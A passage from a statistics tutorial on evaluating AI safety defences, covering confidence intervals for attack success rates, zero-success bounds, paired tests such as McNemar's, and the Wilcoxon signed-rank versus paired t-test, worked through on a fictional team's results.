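The bootstrap does no better than the Wald interval because it has the same weakness. If all the observed scores are 0, every resample is all zeros too, and the interval has zero width. This happens often in small samples, for example 74% of the time with 15 prompts and a true rate of 2%. In the worst combination of rate and sample size, the bootstrap interval contained the true rate only 16.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Wilson and 95.0% for Clopper–Pearson.

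These averages depend on the rates that Arawjo chose, and seven of the 12 lie within 10 points of 0% or 100%. He also drew small samples from real benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The bootstrap interval contained that score 85.5% of the time with 15 items and 95.3% with 100, while the Wilson interval stayed at about 96%. The gap between the two methods was smaller than in the simulations, probably because fewer of the real scores were extreme. A safety benchmark on which nearly all attacks fail does have an extreme rate, so it is closer to the harder simulated cases.

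How much the dispute matters depends on the rate as well as the number of prompts. For the fictional team's 200 prompts, the Wilson intervals are 15.0% to 26.1% for defence A and 9.0% to 18.4% for defence B. Each limit is within one percentage point of the Wald limit, so the choice of method wouldn't change the conclusion. But if B had let only one attack through, the Wald interval would have included negative rates. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the CLT is safe, because it would depend on the context. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

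For a single pass-or-fail rate, this argument is convincing. The Python library SciPy computes both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals in one line, so there is little reason to use the Wald formula. Miller's standard-error approach is more useful in other settings because it also works for graded scores and extends to related prompts, whereas the basic Wilson formula covers only independent pass-or-fail results. Both sides agree that a simple success rate does not need the bootstrap, Miller because he finds it superfluous and Bowyer and colleagues because it is inaccurate in small samples.

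### What zero successes can support

Even if none of n attacks succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is θ, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − θ)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for θ gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

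If none of 100 prompts succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3%. The Clopper–Pearson limit is higher, at 3.6%, because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three puts the full 5% on one side. A paper should state which kind of limit it reports. A team needs about 300 prompts without a success to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

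The n in this rule is the number of independent prompts. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts do not lower the limit to 0.3%, because the attack might always work on a small group of untested prompts, and repeating the tested ones would not reveal this. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the benchmark, under the attack the team ran. Real attackers look for prompts that work instead of drawing them at random, so their success rate can be far higher. And if the judge misses some harmful responses, the true number of successes may not have been zero.

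Bayesian conclusions are unusually sensitive to the prior when there are no successes. After 0 of 100, the upper limit is 3.6% under the uniform prior and 2.5% under the Jeffreys prior. The probability that the true rate is below 1% is about 64% under the uniform prior and 84% under the Jeffreys prior, although both are meant to be neutral. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, conclude from such conflicts that analysts should put what they already know into the prior. When testing a defence, this could be the results of an earlier version. Bowyer and colleagues are wary of such priors because the information behind them is often unreliable and the choice of prior can bias the result. A reasonable compromise is to also report the result under a neutral prior, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the test.

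An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three limits makes the result increasingly pessimistic, and that it is incoherent to compare such a limit for one option with an ordinary estimate for another. Suppose one defence stops all 100 attacks and another lets 10 of 1,000 through. Comparing the first defence's upper limit of 3% with the second's observed rate of 1% would make the first look worse only because its test was smaller.

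### Two intervals do not replace one for the difference

Two rates can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap, whether those are Wilson or Wald intervals. Suppose defence A had let 44 of 200 attacks through instead of 40. Its Wilson interval would be 16.8% to 28.2%, which overlaps with B's interval of 9.0% to 18.4%. But an interval for the difference between the two rates, treating the two sets of results as independent, would be 1.5 to 16.4 percentage points, which excludes zero.

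That interval comes from a method published by Newcombe in 1998, which combines the two Wilson intervals. If d is the difference p̂_A − p̂_B, and l and u are the lower and upper Wilson limits for each defence, the limits for the difference are

d − √((p̂_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p̂_B)²) and d + √((u_A − p̂_A)² + (p̂_B − l_B)²).

For the team's actual results, 40 and 26 successes, this gives −0.3 to 14.3 points.

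The Wald formula for a difference has the same problem with zero successes. Suppose one defence lets through none of 100 attacks and another lets through 4 of a different 100. The first has an estimated standard error of zero, so the formula treats its rate as known exactly. The resulting interval for the difference, 0.2 to 7.8 points, suggests that the first defence is better, but only because it leaves out the uncertainty in that defence's rate. Newcombe's interval runs from −0.4 to 9.8 points, which includes zero, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.12.

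Neither formula gives the right interval for the fictional team's 7-point gap, because the team tested both defences on the same 200 prompts and the formulas don't account for that pairing.

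## Comparing two methods on the same prompts when each outcome is pass or fail

The fictional team ran both defences on the same 200 prompts, so it can compare the two results prompt by prompt. A prompt on which both defences held, or both failed, does not help to decide which one is better. The evidence comes from the *discordant pairs*, the prompts on which the attack succeeded against one defence but not the other. Both rows of this table fit the team's totals of 40 and 26 successes, but with different numbers of discordant pairs:

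| Case | Succeeds against both | Only against A | Only against B | Against neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 22 | 18 | 4 | 156 |
| Scattered | 6 | 34 | 20 | 140 |

In the overlapping case, defence A also fails on most of the prompts that defence B fails on, while in the scattered case the two mostly fail on different prompts. The gap is 14 prompts, or 7 points, in both cases.

### Why pairing usually narrows the interval

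Let A and B be the scores of one prompt under the two defences, each 0 or 1. The variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term. For pass-or-fail scores, the variances are 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.160 for A and 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.113 for B. The covariance is the share of prompts that beat both defences minus 0.20 × 0.13 = 0.026, the share expected if the defences failed independently.

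In the overlapping case, 11% of prompts beat both, so the covariance is 0.11 − 0.026 = 0.084. This reduces the variance of the difference from 0.273 to 0.105. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.7 without pairing. In the scattered case, only 3% of prompts beat both, so the covariance is 0.004 and pairing barely reduces the standard error, to 3.6 points.

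When the two sets of scores have equal variances, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves that variance. Miller gives a reduction of a third for this correlation, which appears to be a slip. With his variances of 1/12 and covariance of 1/24, the difference has a variance of 1/6 without pairing and 1/12 with it.

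Kotawala measured the gain from pairing in 40 comparisons between five open models on four general benchmarks. The unpaired formula needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one to reach the same power. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and was close to the value predicted by 1/(1 − ρ). These comparisons used accuracy scores, and pairing may help less with two defences if they fail on the same prompts less often than two language models miss the same questions.

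Pairing does not reduce the variance when the covariance is zero. This happens if all prompts are equally hard, or if the prompts that are hard for one method are no harder than average for the other. It also happens if one defence stops every attack, because its score is then the same on every prompt. A very low attack success rate also limits the reduction. If A's rate is 20% and B's is 1%, at most 1% of prompts can succeed against both, so the covariance is at most 0.008 and pairing removes at most about 9% of the variance. Safety research often compares a weak defence with a nearly perfect one, and in these comparisons pairing narrows the confidence interval only slightly.

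As Bowyer and colleagues point out, the covariance can also be negative. The paired interval is then wider than the unpaired one. If no prompt succeeded against both defences, the standard error in the example would be 4.0 points. The wider interval would be correct, because an unpaired analysis of such data understates the uncertainty.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares the two kinds of discordant pair. Let b be the number of prompts on which the attack succeeds only against defence A, and c the number on which it succeeds only against defence B. The difference between the two success rates across n prompts is (b − c)/n, because prompts with the same result under both defences cancel out. If the true rates are equal, each discordant prompt is equally likely to count towards b or c, so the split between them should look like the result of b + c tosses of a fair coin.

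*The exact form* computes the probability from the binomial distribution. In the overlapping case there are 22 discordant prompts, 18 on one side and 4 on the other. The probability of 4 or fewer heads in 22 fair tosses is

(1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315) / 2²² = 0.0022,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 heads. An equally lopsided split in the other direction would have counted too, so the team doubles this and gets p = 0.0043.

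The exact test is conservative because counts are whole numbers. With 22 discordant prompts, a 17–5 split gives p = 0.017 and a 16–6 split gives p = 0.052. A team using a cut-off of 0.05 can therefore reject the null hypothesis only when the split is 17–5 or more lopsided, which makes the false alarm rate 1.7% rather than 5%.

*The mid-p form* reduces this caution by counting only half the probability of the observed split in each tail. For a split of 18 and 4, it gives p = 0.0026. For 16 and 6, it gives p = 0.035, so the team would also reject at that split, and its false alarm rate with 22 discordant prompts would be 5.2%. The mid-p test's false alarm rate stays close to the nominal rate but can exceed it.

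*The chi-square form* replaces the binomial distribution with a normal approximation. If the true rates are equal, b − c has a mean of zero and a variance of about b + c, so the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

which the team compares with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For 18 and 4 it is 196/22 = 8.9, and p = 0.0028. A continuity correction subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring, which brings the result closer to the exact one. Here it gives p = 0.0056.

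The four versions differ most when there are few discordant prompts, which is typical when both defences are strong. Suppose A lets 5 of 200 attacks through and B lets none. The exact p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, while the mid-p test gives 0.031 and the uncorrected chi-square test gives 0.025. With five or fewer discordant prompts, the exact test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, however many prompts the benchmark contains. The chi-square result is unreliable here because the normal approximation is poor with so few discordant prompts.

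### The sign test, the permutation test and the bootstrap

The exact McNemar test is the same as the *sign test*, an older method for paired data. The sign test drops the pairs with no difference and counts the positive and negative differences. For pass-or-fail data, those counts are b and c.

A *paired permutation test* reaches the same result by shuffling labels. If the two defences are equivalent on every prompt, swapping the labels A and B on any prompt gives an equally likely result. The analyst decides at random whether to swap the labels on each prompt, recomputes the difference in success rates, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Swapping changes nothing on a prompt where both results are the same, and on a discordant prompt a coin toss decides which defence gets which result.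 The test therefore coincides with the exact McNemar test, as Kotawala notes.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that runs both tests. For the permutation test, the library tries every possible pattern of swaps for up to 12 prompts and samples patterns at random for more. Random sampling limits how small the p-value can be, with a minimum of 0.0001 for 9,999 shuffles. For pass-or-fail data, the binomial formula avoids this limit and is faster. The permutation test is more useful for graded scores, where no such formula exists.

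The *paired bootstrap* resamples prompts, keeping the two results for each prompt together, and recomputes the difference each time. The analyst rejects equality if the resulting 95% interval excludes zero. Resampling the scores for A and B separately breaks the pairing and gives an unpaired interval.

### An interval for the difference

A p-value does not show how large the difference might be, so the team also needs an interval. Each prompt's difference is 1, 0 or −1, and the estimated standard error of the mean difference simplifies to

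SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The simple 95% interval is (b − c)/n ± 1.96 SE. In the overlapping case, this is 7 ± 4.5 points, or 2.5 to 11.5.

This is a Wald interval, and it has the same weakness as the one for a single rate: its width is zero if there are no discordant prompts. The *Bonett–Price interval* adds 1 to both b and c and 2 to n, and applies the same formula. For two defences that gave identical results on all of 100 prompts, it runs from −2.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

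Arawjo also tested intervals for paired data. For pass-or-fail scores he recommends the Bonett–Price interval, whose coverage stayed at or above 90% in every combination of data and sample size. A modified May–Johnson interval was narrower and did well on average, but its coverage dropped to 80% in the worst case. None of the bootstrap intervals reached 95% coverage on paired pass-or-fail data, even with 100 items. evalci reports a bootstrap interval alongside each of its paired tests, and it would be safer to replace that interval on a small benchmark.

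Arawjo recommends the mid-p test for the p-value. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks differences by size, had slightly more power even on pass/fail data, but he decided against it partly because it contradicted the Bonett–Price interval about three times as often as the mid-p test did. A paper that reports a significant p-value with an interval that includes zero, or the reverse, will confuse its readers, so it makes sense to choose the test and the interval together.

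### Opposite verdicts from the same totals

The full results for the fictional team are as follows.

| Method | Overlapping (18 and 4) | Scattered (34 and 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired two-proportion test | p = 0.059 | p = 0.059 |
| Exact McNemar | p = 0.004 | p = 0.076 |
| Mid-p | p = 0.003 | p = 0.058 |
| Chi-square | p = 0.003 | p = 0.057 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | p = 0.006 | p = 0.077 |
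| Simple 95% interval, in points | 2.5 to 11.5 | −0.1 to 14.1 |
| Bonett–Price 95% interval, in points | 2.3 to 11.6 | −0.3 to 14.1 |

The unpaired test uses only the totals, so it gives the same result in both cases. Any of the paired tests, which use the per-prompt results, gives strong evidence that B lets fewer attacks through in the overlapping case but shows no significant difference in the scattered case.

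The exact test would give p = 0.0001 if there were 14 discordant prompts, all favoring the same method, and p = 0.11 if there were 66, split 40 to 26. These are the two extremes, so a paper that reports only "20% against 13% on 200 prompts" is consistent with any p-value between them.

Real leaderboards contain similar contrasts. In Kotawala's data from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions, the closely related models calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b differ by 1.18 percentage points. One is right and the other wrong on only 364 questions, split 253 to 111, and the exact p-value is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz differ by 1.88 points, but only one of them is right on 3,134 questions, split 1,680 to 1,454, and the p-value is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Both gaps are significant, but the evidence is far stronger for the smaller one.

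Authors can solve this problem by publishing the result for every prompt. If they can't release the prompts themselves, the four counts in the first table of this section are enough for every calculation here. Even a correlation helps, because a reader can put it into Miller's formula

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 ρ SE_A SE_B).

With the example's standard errors of 2.8 and 2.4 points and the overlapping case's correlation of 0.62, this again gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the difference. Miller recommends that technical reports include these correlations along with the paired differences and their standard errors.

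### When the verdict depends on the test

Kotawala checked five paired tests on simulated pass-or-fail data. Each trial had 500 prompts, and he ran 1,500 trials in each of five settings, which differed in the success rate and the correlation between the two methods. To measure power, he set the true difference so that the standard formula predicted 80% power.

| Test | Largest deviation from a 5% false alarm rate | Median power | Largest deviation from 80% power |
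|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.9 points | 0.79 | 5.3 points |
| Mid-p | 0.8 points | 0.79 | 5.9 points |
| Paired bootstrap | 0.9 points | 0.79 | 5.2 points |
| Exact | 1.1 points | 0.76 | 10.2 points |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.1 points | 0.76 | 10.6 points |

All five tests kept the false alarm rate close to 5%, and the two conservative ones typically lost only about 3 percentage points of power, so the choice of test matters little at this size. The bootstrap's good result is consistent with Arawjo's warning, which concerns benchmarks of 100 items or fewer. Kotawala simulated success rates of 50% to 90%, which are equivalent by symmetry to attack success rates of 10% to 50%. The simulation therefore does not show how the tests behave when a defence lets through only 1% or 2% of attacks.

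Kotawala also applied four of these tests, all but the continuity-corrected one, to the seven closest pairs of models in his 40 comparisons. For six pairs, none of the tests showed a significant difference. The results were mixed only for the 0.46-point gap mentioned at the start of the report, between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on the benchmark HellaSwag. Gemma alone answered 295 questions correctly, and Llama alone answered 249. The chi-square and mid-p tests both give p = 0.049, the exact test gives p = 0.054, and the bootstrap interval includes zero.

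The p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 are almost equally strong evidence, and they lead to different verdicts only because the conventional cut-off of 0.05 lies between them. If one of the 295 questions on which the models differed had come out the same for both, the chi-square p-value would have been 0.053, also above the cut-off. Because one answer in 10,042 can change the verdict, the result should not be used to claim that one model is better or that the two are equal. The simple interval for the difference, which runs from almost exactly zero to 0.9 points, summarizes the data better than either verdict.

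The fictional team could be in the same position. With a gap of 14 prompts, the exact test is significant at the 0.05 level with up to 44 discordant prompts, while the chi-square and mid-p tests are significant with up to 50. Between these limits, the team could get the result it wanted by choosing the test after seeing the data. Its false alarm rate would then be closer to that of the most lenient test, whichever test it reported.

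The remedy is to choose the test before running the comparison. The mid-p test is a reasonable default because it has more power than the exact test and handles small counts better than the chi-square test. The exact test is better when a false claim would have serious consequences, for example when a developer will replace a working defence because of the result. Evalci automatically uses the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected chi-square test above that. Both tests are conservative, so the choice between them rarely changes the verdict. For the HellaSwag pair, Evalci's rule gives p = 0.054.

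### The Bayesian paired interval

Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian interval for paired data. Their model gives each prompt two hidden scores, one per method, drawn from normal distributions with correlation ρ. A method succeeds on a prompt when its hidden score is positive. The two success rates have uniform priors, and the prior for ρ puts more weight on positive values.

The posterior has no simple formula, so Bowyer and colleagues approximate it with *importance sampling*. They draw 10,000 combinations of the two success rates and the correlation from the prior, and weight each one by how probable it makes the observed results. They then resample the combinations according to these weights and take the middle 95% of the differences between the two success rates as the interval.

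In their simulations with 3 to 100 prompts, this method's intervals came much closer to the intended coverage than bootstrap intervals or those based on the central limit theorem, which were too narrow in small samples. As with their intervals for a single rate, the main simulation drew its true values from the priors the method assumes. They also consider it reasonable to use a simpler version that ignores the pairing and computes a separate posterior for each of the two methods being compared, though it generally gives wider intervals.

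Arawjo later found that the paired method performs worse beyond about 125 prompts. His simulations also show that the Bonett–Price interval has better worst-case coverage, controls false alarms better, and runs much faster. The sampling step is the likely cause of the paired method's decline. As the number of prompts grows, nearly all of the combinations drawn from the prior become implausible given the data, and the interval depends on the few that remain. For the overlapping case with 200 prompts, a rough calculation suggests that the 10,000 draws are equivalent to only about ten independent draws from the posterior, far too few to locate the ends of a 95% interval.

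If this explanation is right, the problem is in the computation rather than in Bayesian analysis itself, and a simpler model avoids it. The team can put a uniform prior on the four cell probabilities in its table, which gives a closed-form posterior (a Dirichlet distribution). Under this model, the probability that A has the higher true success rate is 99.9% in the overlapping case and about 97% in the scattered case. Bowyer and colleagues use the same kind of model elsewhere in their paper for another metric built from four counts.

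The 97% probability and the p-value of 0.076 come from the same 54 discordant prompts, but the probability may sound like stronger evidence. This is partly because it concerns only one direction, while the p-value includes lopsided splits in both. Under the uniform prior, large differences are also plausible from the outset. If most new defences are barely better than the old ones, a realistic prior would give a lower probability.

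### When an unpaired test is the right one

An unpaired test is correct when the two methods were tested on different prompts, for example when a team randomly divides a pool of prompts between two defences to save money. Miller notes that the unpaired formula also applies to scores from two separate reports that used different random subsets of a benchmark. The two subsets must come from the same population, or the difference in scores may reflect the prompts rather than the methods.

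The other case is a published comparison that gives only totals, where an unpaired test is usually the only one available even though the underlying data were paired. This test is conservative if the covariance between the two sets of results is positive. Chandrahas used this approach to compare the accuracy of nine language models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, because the per-question results were not public. After correcting for the number of comparisons, he found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The smallest was 0.8 points, between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He argues that a paired analysis could only reduce the number of non-significant gaps. This holds if the models tend to get the same questions wrong, which is likely for MMLU but less certain for two defences that work in different ways.

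A reader who knows the totals and that both methods faced the same prompts can also calculate the largest possible p-value. It occurs when the successful attacks on A and B overlap as little as possible, because this gives the most discordant prompts. If A had let 40 attacks through and B only 15, there could be at most 55 discordant prompts, and the exact test would still give p of about 0.001, so the totals alone would establish a significant difference. For 40 against 26, the largest possible p-value is 0.11, so the reader needs the per-prompt results.

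Pairing is still worth using when some results are missing, but the missing results need careful handling. To compare four commercial models, Kotawala sent 3,000 questions to each and kept only the 1,350 on which no model returned an error. In a safety test, errors may come from a provider's content filter, which is most likely to block the most harmful prompts. Dropping those prompts would remove the cases where the defences matter most. If the filter is part of the system under test, a blocked prompt should stay in the comparison as a failed attack.

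## Comparing graded scores: the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and the paired t-test

Many judges grade a response instead of passing or failing it, for example on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 or a rating scale from 1 to 5. When two methods are tested on the same prompts, the difference on each prompt has a size as well as a direction. The paired t-test averages these differences, while the Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces their sizes with ranks. The two tests usually give similar p-values, but they can lead to different conclusions when a new defence makes many responses slightly safer and a few much more harmful.

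### The paired t-test

Suppose the fictional team tests its two defences on eight target models. For each model it subtracts the ASR with defence B from the ASR with defence A, so a positive number means B let fewer attacks through. The differences, in percentage points, are +9, +6, +4, +3, +2, −1, +7 and −5.

The null hypothesis of the paired t-test is that the true mean difference is zero. The test divides the observed mean D̄ by its estimated standard error:

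t = D̄ / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the n differences. Here the mean is 3.1 points, s is 4.5 and the standard error is 1.6, so t is 1.96. The team compares this with a t distribution with n − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution because eight values give only a rough estimate of s. The two-sided p-value is 0.09. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the mean, from −0.7 to 6.9 points.

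The paired t-test requires only the *mean* of the differences to be approximately normal, as Urbano (2026) points out in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*. By the central limit theorem, this becomes true for almost any distribution as the sample grows. Textbooks often present the t-test more narrowly, as a method for normally distributed data. Of the 25 statistics textbooks Urbano reviewed, only two identified the assumption about the mean. Five assumed normality of the raw scores, which need not be normal even when their differences are.

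### The signed-rank procedure

Frank Wilcoxon published his test in 1945. According to Urbano, he wanted to simplify calculations done by hand, not to handle data that aren't normal. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the difference for each pair.
2. Remove the differences that equal zero.
3. Rank the rest by absolute size, with 1 for the smallest. Tied differences share the average of their ranks.
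4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences (W⁺) and of the negative differences (W⁻).
5. Calculate how often the smaller sum would be at least this small if every difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

For the eight target models, the ranks are as follows.

| Difference | −1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | −5 | +6 | +7 | +9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

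W⁻ is 1 + 5 = 6 and W⁺ is 30. Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 possible sign patterns, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. In 14 of them the negative ranks add up to 6 or less: the pattern with no negative difference, six with one, six with two, and one with three (ranks 1, 2 and 3). Doubling the 14 to include the opposite direction gives p = 28/256, or 0.11.

For larger samples, software uses a normal approximation. Under the null hypothesis, W⁺ has a mean of n(n + 1)/4 and, without ties, a variance of n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing machine-learning classifiers, describes the approximation as adequate above about 10 pairs. For the eight models, the approximation gives z = 1.68 and p = 0.09.

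Wilcoxon proposed removing zeros, as in step 2, and most software still does so by default. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) follows this rule when comparing the scores language models gave papers before and after changes to the text. The rule can make the evidence for a new defence look stronger when one result is worse. Suppose 13 target models have differences of +1, +2 and so on up to +11, one of −12, and one of 0. Removing the zero gives a p of 0.034. If that difference had been −0.1 instead, p would have been 0.027.

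In 1959, John Pratt proposed a different rule, which is to rank the zeros together with the other differences and then drop them, so the remaining ranks start higher. In the example this gives p = 0.024, which lies between the values for a slightly positive difference (0.021) and a slightly negative one (0.027), as it should. Pratt's rule is the better choice when there are many zeros, but neither rule counts a zero as evidence that the methods perform alike. A paper should therefore state how many pairs showed no difference.

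### The smallest p-value that a few pairs can give

The most extreme result for n pairs is that all the differences have the same sign. Only two of the 2ⁿ sign patterns are this extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

| Pairs with a nonzero difference | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.008 |

With five target models, the exact test cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level, even if the new defence is far better on all five. In Urbano's simulations with five pairs, the Wilcoxon test almost never rejected the null hypothesis. The paired permutation test in Chandrahas's library has the same limit because it lists the same sign patterns. The limit also applies when a team uses five random seeds as its pairs.

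The normal approximation can hide this limit. If a defence lowers the ASR by exactly 3 points on each of five models, all the differences are tied, and the approximation without a continuity correction gives p = 0.025, while the exact value is still 0.0625. Software often switches to the approximation when there are ties, so a significant signed-rank result from five pairs is worth checking against the exact p-value.

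The t-test has no such limit. Differences of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 points give a p-value of about 0.0001. But that value is reliable only if the differences are close to normally distributed, and five numbers are too few to check this. In Urbano's simulations with five pairs, the t-test's false alarm rate at the 0.05 level ranged from 2.4% for a distribution with several peaks to 18.9% for the most skewed data.

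### The null hypothesis is symmetry

The calculation in step 5 assumes that a difference of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the null hypothesis is that the distribution of differences is symmetric about zero. *A framework for paired-sample hypothesis testing for high-dimensional data* (2023) states that the usual interpretation of the test assumes the differences are independent draws from one distribution that is symmetric around its median. The mean and the median are then equal, so a significant result is evidence that both differ from zero.

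Without symmetry, a significant result does not establish either conclusion. Many papers nevertheless describe the test as a comparison of medians, including *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of coding agents. *The robusTest package* (2022) explains that the test is not correctly calibrated for this purpose when the differences are asymmetric. Suppose harmfulness falls by 0.125 on 50 prompts and rises by 0.5 on another 50. Zero is a median of these differences, and the sign test, which only counts directions, finds as many rises as falls. But the signed-rank test gives z = 4.4, because the rises are larger and therefore have all the high ranks.

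W⁺ can also be defined using the averages of all pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself. If no difference is zero, W⁺ is the number of these averages that are positive, with an average of exactly zero counting as half. In a large sample, the test therefore rejects when the average of two randomly chosen differences is clearly more likely to fall on one side of zero than the other. Statisticians call the median of the distribution of these averages the *pseudomedian*. The robusTest package includes a corrected signed-rank test that does not require symmetry, but it does not test the mean either.

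### The Hodges–Lehmann estimate and interval

The median of all these averages, the *Hodges–Lehmann estimate*, is the estimate that matches the signed-rank test. Eight differences give 8 × 9/2 = 36 averages. For example, the average of +9 and −5 is 2, and the average of −5 and −1 is −3. Six of the averages are negative, which matches W⁻ = 6. The median is 3.25 points.

The ends of the confidence interval come from the same sorted list. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that W⁻ is 3 or less is 5/256, or about 2%. The team therefore leaves out the three smallest and the three largest averages. The remaining ones run from −1.0 to 7.0 points, and this interval has a confidence level of 96.1%. An exact level of 95% is impossible with eight pairs because the rank sums are whole numbers. For larger samples without ties, the number of averages to leave out at each end is approximately

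n(n + 1)/4 − 1.96 √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24).

The team could report that defence B lowered the ASR by 3.25 points, with a 96% interval from −1.0 to 7.0 and an exact p of 0.11. The interval and the test will agree if both use the same rank distribution and cut-off. The interval also relies on the differences being symmetric, so it does not describe the mean when they are skewed.

Arawjo's evalstats package instead reports the rank-biserial correlation, an effect size equal to the difference between the two rank sums divided by their total, here (30 − 6)/36 = 0.67. It summarises how consistently the ranks favour one method but does not measure how many points the ASR fell, so it cannot replace the interval.

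### Many small improvements and a few serious failures

A team replaces an old defence with a new one and grades the responses to 100 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. With the new defence, harmfulness falls by 0.125 on 70 prompts, stays the same on 20, and rises by 1.0 on 10. On those 10 prompts, the old defence blocked the attack completely and the new one let through a fully harmful answer.

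The falls total 8.75 and the rises total 10, so mean harmfulness has risen by 0.0125. The signed-rank result is nevertheless strongly in favour of the new defence. The 70 falls share ranks 1 to 70, so each gets the average rank of 35.5, and the 10 rises share ranks 71 to 80, so each gets 75.5. A rise is eight times as large as a fall, but its rank is only about twice as high. The rank sums are 2,485 for the falls and 755 for the rises. If rises and falls were equally likely, each sum would have a mean of 1,620 and, allowing for ties, a standard deviation of 191. The rank sum for the falls is therefore 4.5 standard deviations above its expected value. Using Pratt's rule for zeros increases this to 5.3.

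| Analysis | Result | Better defence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank test | z = 4.5, p = 0.000006 | New |
| Hodges–Lehmann estimate, zeros included | Change of −0.06 | New |
| Paired t-test | Mean change +0.01 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.08), p = 0.71 | Unclear |
| Exact McNemar test on serious failures | 10 new failures, none removed, p = 0.002 | Old |

In the last row, a response counts as a serious failure if it scores at least 0.5, and all the small falls are assumed to be below that line, for example from 0.25 to 0.125. Depending on the analysis, the same 100 prompts give a highly significant result for the new defence, no significant difference, or a significant result for the old one.

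All of these calculations are correct. The new defence did better on seven-eighths of the prompts where harmfulness changed, so the signed-rank result is reasonable evidence that a typical response became less harmful. A developer who wants to limit total harm needs the mean, and the t-test shows that 100 prompts are too few to tell whether it rose or fell. However, the mean lets eight reductions of 0.125 offset one fully harmful answer. Attackers look for prompts that work, so the ten new failures probably matter more than either the typical change or the mean change. A team comparing defences on a graded scale should therefore also report the share of responses above a harmfulness threshold chosen in advance.

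More data would not resolve the disagreement. With 500 prompts in the same proportions, the signed-rank test would give z = 10.1, while the change would still not be significant on the t-test (p = 0.40).

### Simulations of the two tests

Urbano measured how often skewed differences cause false alarms. He first measured the skewness of real differences in 53,703 comparisons between search systems. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution, and its absolute value in these comparisons was about 0.5 at the median, 1.5 at the 90th percentile and 3 at the 99th. He then simulated differences with a true mean of zero, drawing 100,000 samples for each combination of skewness and sample size. The table gives the share of samples in which each test was significant at the 0.05 level. This share should be 5%.

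| Skewness | t-test, 50 pairs | Wilcoxon, 50 pairs | t-test, 500 pairs | Wilcoxon, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 45.2% |
| 1.5 | 5.8% | 14.1% | 5.1% | 75.7% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 31.6% | 5.4% | 99.2% |

As the sample grows, the t-test improves because the distribution of the mean gets closer to normal, but the Wilcoxon test gets worse because the asymmetry becomes easier to detect. Heavy tails and coarse scales caused little trouble for either test with 50 or more pairs.

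Urbano concludes that researchers who evaluate search systems should stop using the Wilcoxon test. His argument applies to claims about means. A significant result is not an error if the claim is only that the differences are not symmetric about zero. His skewness figures come from search systems, and harmfulness scores may be skewed differently. The differences in the defence example have a skewness of about 2.6, which is high but within the range he observed.

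Arawjo tested the same methods on simulated evaluation scores and recommends the Wilcoxon test for graded data. The table gives false alarm rates and power averaged over his scenarios, which focus on small samples of up to about 100 items. The real scores come from language model benchmarks.

| Test | False alarms, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores | Power, real scores | False alarms, 1–5 ratings | Power, 1–5 ratings |
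|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 4.9% | 54.2% | 72.9% | 4.7% | 49.2% |
| Wilcoxon | 4.8% | 53.7% | 69.6% | 4.1% | 47.2% |
| Permutation | 4.8% | 54.1% | 72.4% | 2.7% | 43.2% |
| Sign test | 3.2% | 43.9% | 63.5% | 2.5% | 40.8% |

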